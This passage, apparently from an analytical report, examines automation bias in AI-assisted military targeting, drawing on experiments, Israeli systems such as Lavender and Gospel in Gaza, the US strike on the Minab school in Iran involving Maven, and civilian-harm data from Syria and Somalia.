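A second study, with 485 people, tested time pressure by giving some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as those without a limit, 72.3 per cent of the time against 74.6 per cent. But time pressure did affect how people fared when they rejected wrong advice. Shaw and Nave pooled the cases from their three studies in which someone had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. Under time pressure, the share of cases in which the person rejected that answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points,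 to 6.2 per cent, while the share in which the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose to 13.8 per cent. Similarly, a hurried reviewer might doubt that a building is a barracks without having time to establish what it is.

### When the machine answers first

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's conclusion to shift toward the first answer they see. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants answered before they saw the advice. With targeting software, the vehicle often already has a label when the analyst first looks at it.

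The nearest evidence on this arrangement comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

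In the fourth study, some participants saw the AI's advice without asking for it. They declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent for participants who saw no advice. When the researchers paid 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, the figures were 7 and 39 per cent. In the second study, where participants chose whether to ask the AI and had no money at stake, access to it raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

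Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare advice given before and after people had formed a view, so they did not isolate anchoring. Their result still matters for targeting, because an analyst who cannot tell whether thirty men are fighters or labourers ought to say so. NATO's presumption in favour of civilian objects applies only when doubt remains, so it offers no protection if a confident label has removed the doubt without any new evidence.

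Advice can also shift judgements about values. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did ten of the 21 with a human. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

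No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of these cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the similar results for robots and humans fit the West Point experiment, in which cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Officers may well have deferred to trusted human analysts in the same way long before they had software.

### Distrust, experience and feedback

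People also make mistakes when they ignore a good system. In Shaw and Nave's second study, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. Without a time limit, they solved 51.5 per cent of the puzzles. Regular users solved 80.0 per cent when the chatbot was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of this research from the researchers' own business school, says that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. In targeting, distrust can also kill civilians, for example if a reviewer dismisses an AI system's correct warning that a building has become a shelter.

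People's reliance on AI seems to change with experience, but not steadily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, including the 702 members of the public in the West Point comparison. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the most background. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to AI could lead sceptics to trust it too much. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of experience, so other differences between the groups may explain the results.

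Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, randomly assigned one group to earn money for correct answers and learn after each puzzle whether they had been right. That group rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. This is good evidence that people can learn to be selective, although even the paid group accepted most of the wrong advice. Targeting staff seldom get such feedback, and may wait weeks to learn what a building was, or never find out.

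### Evidence that the approver never sees

Scepticism about a system's suggestions helps little if the person approving them has no information to check them against. Manson told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He had little information about why the software had flagged them, so his approvals are not evidence that the targets were valid, though all of them may have been.

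Even a reviewer who can see the underlying images may miss an error that fits what they already believe. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl gives the example of software that identifies possible threats by how people walk. It might flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. A reviewer who also finds the gait suspicious will probably not notice the mistake. Greipl thinks rules guaranteeing time for review may help but probably won't be enough, since that reviewer can look for longer and still reach the same conclusion.

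Omissions are even harder to catch because there is nothing on the list to question. Some deprive the attacker of a military opportunity, such as when the detector misses a missile launcher. Others endanger civilians, such as when the software drops a report that a family has moved in, or never looks for one.

The experiments described so far measured how people respond to advice they receive. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not test omissions, because participants could correct an answer only after advice had appeared. The low error rate at West Point therefore does not show whether cadets would notice a missing warning.

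Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a human placed at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that focusing on the final approval draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses raised a similar concern in the US Congress in September 2026, testifying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

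### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Crews made deadly errors with automated systems long before current AI tools. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

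The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower version, in which the crew misread correct data under pressure rather than knowingly overruling a machine. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending fighter. The investigators concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that stress and the crew's expectation of an attack had probably distorted their reading of the data.

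In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. British investigators found that the Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. They also pointed to the crew's training, the rules of engagement and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. A US Defense Science Board task force later criticised the Patriot units' largely automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes army and navy air-defence incidents among its case studies of over-reliance on automation, alongside accidents involving Tesla cars and Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

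### How far a laboratory resembles a targeting staff

Air-defence crews and many experimental participants have seconds or minutes to decide, while a staff preparing a planned attack may have days. Its members can also request new imagery, argue with colleagues and consult a lawyer, whereas the participants worked alone. These advantages should make a staff better at catching mistakes.

Military use also differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken the approver's judgement. The advisers were wrong about half the time in some experiments and nearly always in others. A system in military use would presumably be right far more often, which can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Bode adds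 that people defer more under stress. Staff may also use the same system for months while their superiors wait for more targets.

Holbrook and colleagues say that they designed their task to make the stakes feel grave, not to model military procedure. Even the West Point cadets were students with an average age of about 23, and the researchers call for tests on experienced officers and on teams. Applying any of these percentages to a real targeting cell would therefore be a mistake. Across puzzles, film questions and simulated drone strikes, people grew more confident when a machine supplied or endorsed an answer, whether or not the answer was right. An officer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the file.

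### What a review catches, and how long it can take

The result of a review depends heavily on how people do it. In an invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers who check each file independently catch 80 of the errors, while reviewers who tend to defer to the software catch 30. For simplicity, neither group rejects any correct nominations. A third group distrusts the software so much that it rejects half the list regardless of the evidence.

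| | Independent | Deferential | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations caught | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Total approved | 920 | 970 | 500 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2.2% | 7.2% | 10% |

A human approved every target in all three columns, but the deferential reviewers let through three and a half times as many errors as the independent ones. Reviewers who distrust indiscriminately approve fewer targets, but the proportion of errors among those targets stays the same.

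Better software can lead to more missed errors if reviewers become less careful. Suppose an update halves the number of wrong nominations to 50, but the independent reviewers relax and catch only 30 per cent of them. They would then miss 35 errors, compared with 20 before the update.

Independent checking also takes time. With 20 reviewers on duty at all times, a staff has 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of review time a day. The two daily totals below are those reported for Maven before and after it gained language models.

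| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers on duty at all times | 28.8 minutes each | 5.8 minutes each |
| 20 reviewers in total, on eight-hour shifts | 9.6 minutes each | 1.9 minutes each |

The first row requires 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Having a second person check each file would halve every figure. Keeping 28.8 minutes per target at the higher rate would take 100 reviewers on duty at once.

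These figures assume that staff review everything the software processes. If the same 20 reviewers on constant duty looked only at targets that forces were about to strike, they would have roughly 85 minutes for each, based on the average of about 340 a day in the first weeks of the Iran war. Commanders can therefore protect review time by limiting how many nominations go forward, but the software then decides more cases that nobody reviews.

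War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that militaries built their oversight around the speed of human decisions and must now redesign it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says the main danger is how people use these systems and over-rely on them. Over-reliance describes a reviewer who has half an hour and does not use it, but with under two minutes per file, even a sceptical reviewer could do little more than read the summary. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who set the procedures and not with the operator's bias. Commanders are likewise at fault if they set a daily target count too high for their reviewers to check.

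## How were AI-supported targets checked in Gaza and Iran?

The fullest evidence of how targeting staff behave in a war, which experiments cannot show, comes from Israel's campaign in Gaza after October 2023 and from the first day of the American war with Iran. Most of it is anonymous testimony that officers and officials gave to journalists, and neither military has published the records that would confirm or refute it.

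### What Israeli officers described

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on three systems in two investigations for *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *Lavender* (April 2024) on six intelligence officers who had served in the war.

| System | What it judged | Human check, according to the officers |
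|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Which buildings and other structures to propose for attack | Someone looked at each target, but did not need to spend long on it |
| Lavender | Which people probably belonged to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad | For junior suspects, about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man |
| Where's Daddy? | Whether a marked person had entered the family home | In some strikes, nobody confirmed that the person was still there |

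Gospel is the least disputed of the three, because the Israeli military described it publicly in November 2023. The military said the system quickly produces recommendations for a human researcher, with the aim that each recommendation completely match the researcher's own identification. A match is reassuring only if the researcher identifies the target without relying on the recommendation. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that with the new system it produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021, and attacked half of them.

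Lavender scored each inhabitant of Gaza on how closely they resembled known fighters. Before the war, the officers said, Israeli forces would bomb a private home to kill a fighter only if that person was a senior commander and staff had first built an individual case. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders extended the practice to junior members. Staff could not build individual cases against so many people, and Lavender at one point marked as many as 37,000.

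About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The officers said that commanders then approved general use of Lavender's lists and no longer required staff to examine the intelligence behind each name.

The widely quoted 10 per cent error rate comes from this check, and it is less reliable than it looks. If the sample held 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000. A bigger doubt is what the checkers counted as correct. One source said the examples used to train Lavender had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as fighters. If the checkers used an equally loose definition,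 they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The error rate also depends on the threshold commanders set, which the officers said changed.

The 20-second check could not have found most of these mistakes. Officers checked the target's sex because the armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be an error. This would catch a fighter's old phone if his wife was now using it, but not if his son or a male neighbour was. It would also miss men who shared a name or nickname with a fighter, another error the officers mentioned. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

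The Where's Daddy? system then supplied the time and place for a strike. It tracked marked people and alerted staff when one of them entered his home, where his family was likely to be too. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and some officers recalled strikes that killed a family after the target had left. In those cases, the software's judgement had been correct in the evening, but the attackers still relied on it in the middle of the night.

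The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior suspect, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. They also said the army estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number of pre-war residents and reducing it in line with how much of the neighbourhood had emptied.

Staff also dropped the usual battle damage assessment for junior targets to save time. This meant nobody had to establish whom a strike had killed, so the army lost its best chance to learn whether the 90 per cent figure was accurate in practice.

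### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case. In a longer statement in June 2024, the military said that such tools are used in the early stages of intelligence work, before corroboration and legal review.

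The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a public talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. There, an officer who headed the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group and looked for others like them. The officer also said that people made the final decisions, which fits the military's account. In April 2024 the *Guardian* reported on a recording of the talk.

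Other parts of the two accounts are compatible. A directive may require an independent examination while an officer under pressure for more targets spends 20 seconds on it. "Database" and "scoring system" may also describe the same software, depending on whether staff use it to look up suspects or to find them. The accounts conflict over what happened between the marking of a suspect and the bombing. Records of how long each officer had a file open and what evidence they consulted would largely settle this.

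### What has emerged about Gaza since

The *Guardian* covered Lavender on the same day as *+972*, but it relied on the same six officers, so its report is not independent corroboration. The *New York Times* provided stronger support in December 2024 with *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They found an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which matches the upper figure the six officers had given Abraham.

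The *New York Times* also reported that the military often used phone activity across a wider neighbourhood to estimate how many civilians were present, and that it sometimes struck several hours after last locating the target. According to the newspaper, commanders tightened some of these rules from November 2023. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

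In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had caught a system's mistake. The system had attached a spreadsheet labelled "finals" to people's profiles as incriminating evidence, but the spreadsheet was a list of at least 1,000 school pupils due to sit an examination. The officer found the mistake by opening the file and reading it, which required knowledge of Arabic and took longer than checking a person's sex.

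The evidence for the 20-second checks and for the sample behind the 10 per cent figure is still testimony. No outside body has examined Lavender's lists or matched them to particular strikes, so nobody outside the military can say how many people died because of a wrong score.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. Bloomberg's investigation also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Just Security, an online law journal, describes three strikes, and the Associated Press could not establish the number.

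The counts of the dead differ too. The most careful is by Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* at least 175 people had died. Some reports give 168 as the state media's total, while others give it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults.

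The site had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Some pupils were children of Guard officers from the base and others came from local families, but all were civilians.

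The United States did not update its targeting record when the site changed. In 2019 an analyst noticed the alterations and logged them in a digital tool that was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database, the main military intelligence database that staff use to develop targets. The Decoder, a technology news outlet, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but did not update the database. Much of the fault lay in old infrastructure. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

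A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that target developers never learned this. The mistake probably also distorted the collateral damage estimate. Saturday is a school day in Iran, but anyone estimating civilian deaths at a naval facility on a Saturday morning would have had no reason to include several hundred pupils.

### How the target passed review

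In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division ranked high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and Maven's output included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

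In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each target served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. They were describing how the lists were drawn up, and the published accounts do not give the time anyone spent checking what the Minab building was. According to The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg report, after diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

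The site then went through several more reviews. American procedure involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, and officials said that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. If each reviewer starts from the same database entry, they can all repeat the same mistake, so their approvals are not independent checks. In a letter released in July, Senator Tim Kaine referred to the school's inclusion on lists of "verified targets" (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

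Three sources told CNN in July that the target-development platform carried alerts marking intelligence on Iranian targets as out of date and in need of another check. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two of the sources said they did so for "expediency". Citing the same report, Aydogan (2026) writes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later.

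That order of work makes sense if the danger is that a launcher will drive away. It works poorly if the danger is that a building's use has changed, because that can happen over years while the building stays in place. A commander would also learn much less from an alert about an old record than from the word "school". If many records carried the same alert, this one would not have stood out, although commanders would still have known that they were approving attacks based on unverified information.

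If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a recent satellite image with the record of a fixed site, checking 1,000 sites takes 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. The 15-minute figure is invented, and the same analysts had other targets to update. Even so, a force that had drawn up its Iranian target lists in advance could probably have checked the opening list.

Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm might have asked for such a check. The Pentagon had built up these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Bloomberg reported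 that it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

The cuts also stopped work on updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that staff there already knew the list was out of date. An accurate list could have revealed the error without anyone having to doubt the entry in the target database.

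### Accounts of AI's part

Within days of the strike, AI came under suspicion. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that the strike had raised questions about AI use by the United States and Israel, which both used it to process intelligence and identify targets. The same month, CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reported that the preliminary findings pointed to old information about the naval base. Human Rights Watch cited a report that Central Command had built the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

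A week later, Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blaming people rather than the software. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that human analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. An internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

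His own account of the procedure gives a reason for doubt. The military had computer-vision software that could compare satellite images and pick out changes, but the common practice was for a human reviewer to request that comparison after noticing an anomaly. A reviewer who saw nothing odd would not have requested one, so the software may never have been used on Minab even if it could have found the school. It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison.

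Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for AI. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind potential targets. The officials did not know why the personnel expected this. If the officials are right, these staff made an error of omission because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

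Palantir replied that the quality of the data and the task of spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its responsibility, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. The denial and the officials' criticism could therefore both be right, because the software may have done everything the contract required while staff relied on it for something else.

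Palantir has since given Maven a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, including errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times' Bloomberg reporters that it had already caught some anomalies, but this does not show that it would have caught the error in this case. If the 2019 note had remained in an unconnected tool, the feature would have had to find the school from images or public sources. Some staff already left the checking to Maven before it had this feature, and the feature gives them more reason to do so.

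Bloomberg's and CNN's reports together do not establish whether the alerts about old records appeared on the Maven screen or only in the databases that supplied it. The answer would change who is responsible. If the alerts appeared in Maven, the staff who expected such warnings were partly right, and their superiors overrode what the system displayed. If the alerts appeared only in the databases, people further along the chain may have seen no warning in Maven and assumed the records were current.

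Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that the databases used to validate targets did not contain the embassy's correct location, and that no stage of the review had caught the error. An old database entry could have led to an attack on the Minab school without any AI. Maven probably helped staff prepare a very long target list very quickly, and left some of them believing that the list had been checked.

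### The unreleased report and the UN's findings

Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Sources called the omission unprecedented for such a high-profile strike. But a US official told CNN that the formal investigation had replaced that stage because the case needed a body independent of those involved.

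An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted its findings in April. Central Command kept the findings and its interviews of the service members involved, and let only a few officers see the details. Cohen's sources pointed out that commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used this material to avoid repeating the mistake. The official said the delay was due to further examination of failures that went back years.

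The Straits Times reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, wrote that the causes of the strike remained unstated. No release had been reported by early December. A clause in the House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to submit it to the Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, which would mean the 30 days have not begun.

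The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions first, in September. It found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. The Los Angeles Times quoted the mission as saying that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike and another American strike that day were indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects, and so were war crimes. The other strike spread tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

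"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply, and the 18-page report is not binding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that a White House spokeswoman responded by saying the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened, but that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

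### Where the checking failed

According to the officers, Lavender marked men in Gaza as probable fighters, and the people who approved the strikes hardly examined the grounds. At Minab, people had made the classification years earlier, when it was correct. Maven carried it into a new list, and some staff assumed that the software would also detect whether it was out of date. Nobody had given Maven that task, and the people who might have done it were working quickly, had lost their jobs, or had no part in the planning.

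The officers in Gaza knew that they were the check. One of them told Abraham that he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. At Minab, each reviewer could believe in good faith that someone or something else had confirmed the building's function, and the number of stages made this easier. If CNN's account is right, the senior commanders, unlike these reviewers, had a warning that the information was old and decided to go ahead.

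More time to check targets would have helped differently in Gaza and Iran. An officer with half an hour to check a name from Lavender would still have needed evidence beyond the score, such as intercepted messages or a source who knew the man, and for many of the names there may have been little. Evidence about the Minab school already existed in satellite images, business listings and an American analyst's note from 2019. A reviewer with 15 minutes and an instruction to find out what the building was currently used for would have had a good chance of finding that evidence.

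## Do AI judgements make attacks more accurate or less harmful?

People also make deadly targeting errors without software, so the failures in Gaza and at Minab are not enough to decide whether armed forces should hand judgements to it. If a system misidentified fewer people and buildings than analysts do, a force that refused to use it would kill civilians it could have spared. Some scholars call refusing to use AI irresponsible, as Meerveld and colleagues did in the title of their 2023 article, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*.

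### The humanitarian case

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) start from how civilians die. They work at CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. CNA found that when US forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, about half the time it was because they had mistaken them for the enemy, and not because the civilians were near a genuine target, as the forces had assumed. Precision-guided bombs do not prevent such misidentification.

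Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four tasks for AI as a start:

- *Watching the surroundings.* Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire, and miss people who walk or drive into the area. Software could keep watching the wider scene and raise an alert.
- *Spotting changes.* Software could compare the images behind a collateral damage estimate with the latest ones, and flag extra cars beside a house.
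- *Catching swaps.* Surveillance teams sometimes start out following a fighter's vehicle and end up following a civilian's. Software could warn them that it is no longer the same vehicle.
- *Recognising protected symbols.* Operators may miss a red cross or red crescent, especially through an infrared camera that makes colours hard to tell apart. Australian forces have tried out such software in field experiments.

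Lewis and Ilachinski apply these ideas to the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, in which US forces mistook an aid worker for a suicide bomber and did not notice a family in the courtyard. The man had reportedly driven to his aid organisation's premises that day. American analysts treat a visit to a suspected enemy location as evidence against a driver, but had no equivalent process for places that suggest a driver is harmless. Software with a map of humanitarian sites might have supplied that context, and an alert about the family might have led US forces to pause the attack. But Lewis and Ilachinski chose these remedies knowing what had gone wrong, and such a map helps only if it includes the relevant site.

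Software could also check every entry on a no-strike list each night against recent imagery and public listings, which no staff could do by hand. Analysts would then have more time for the doubtful cases.

Critics of targeting software accept part of this argument. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) grants that such tools can sometimes protect civilians by helping to prevent violations of the law of war, but warns that their speed and scale could lead to more harm overall. Nadibaidze and colleagues also list humanitarian advantages among the possible benefits. In 2021 six governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Australia, proposed that the UN talks on autonomous weapons look for ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians.

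The case for AI judgements is most convincing when the software can only object to an attack. The attacker loses some time or a target if the software raises a false alarm. If it fails to warn of a problem, the staff are no worse off than they would be without it, unless they have stopped checking for themselves, as some reportedly had before Minab. When software proposes targets, each false alarm adds a person or a building to a list, and somebody has to notice the mistake and remove the entry.

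In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking new tools to protect civilians. Maven's new feature for rechecking the intelligence behind a target comes closer to what they had in mind. Lewis and Ilachinski also describe a reduction in civilian harm achieved without AI. After CNA analysed incidents in Afghanistan in 2009, commanders changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. CNA is describing the success of its own work, but the example suggests that AI should have to outperform a staff that studies its own mistakes.

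### Comparing people and machines

In the best-known comparison, published by Bloomberg in February 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Maven's accuracy can also fall below 30 per cent in deserts, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Manson's book reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent.

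Computer vision has improved since those early models, but there seems to be no public comparison between human analysts and the versions that Maven used over Iran in 2026. Other published accuracy figures also lack a human comparison. Lewis and Ilachinski cite a Chinese report of 92 per cent accuracy in identifying American military aircraft on runways, where aircraft are relatively easy to see. The Israeli check that put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent did not show how well analysts would have judged the same people.

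A figure such as 60 per cent also leaves out how often the software labels something else as a tank, which is what matters most to civilians. It measures only the share of tanks that the software recognises. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 images each contain one tank, and analysts have time to look at 5,000 images chosen at random. They would see about 50 tanks and recognise 84 per cent of them, or 42. Software that checked every image would recognise 60 per cent of the 1,000 tanks, or 600. If both mislabelled one in 200 of the images without a tank, the analysts would report about 25 false tanks and the software 495.

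The software in this example is worse at recognising tanks but finds 14 times as many, so an army might well want it. It also produces 20 times as many false reports, and the effect on civilians depends on how many of these the reviewers catch.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Even a correct detection can lead to a disastrous attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack on a road about 300 metres away. Two friends were driving a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound, and the human observers missed the friends' vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an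 attack.

Helicopters fired on the vehicle and killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR about the attack that year, but Maven's part became public only with Manson's book in 2026. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

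This detection would pass an accuracy test, since there was a vehicle on the road. Somebody then had to judge whether the people in it were a threat, and the public accounts do not explain how. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Yet Lewis and Ilachinski propose using the same kind of object detection to spot civilians who stray into a target area. Object detection can therefore endanger or protect the people it detects, depending on how operators use it.

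### Somalia before and after Maven

We cannot tell from one case how often Maven makes strikes better or worse. In November 2026, Shabibi looked at more cases, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia. Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase, in December 2017. The table uses the totals in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's investigation.

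| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

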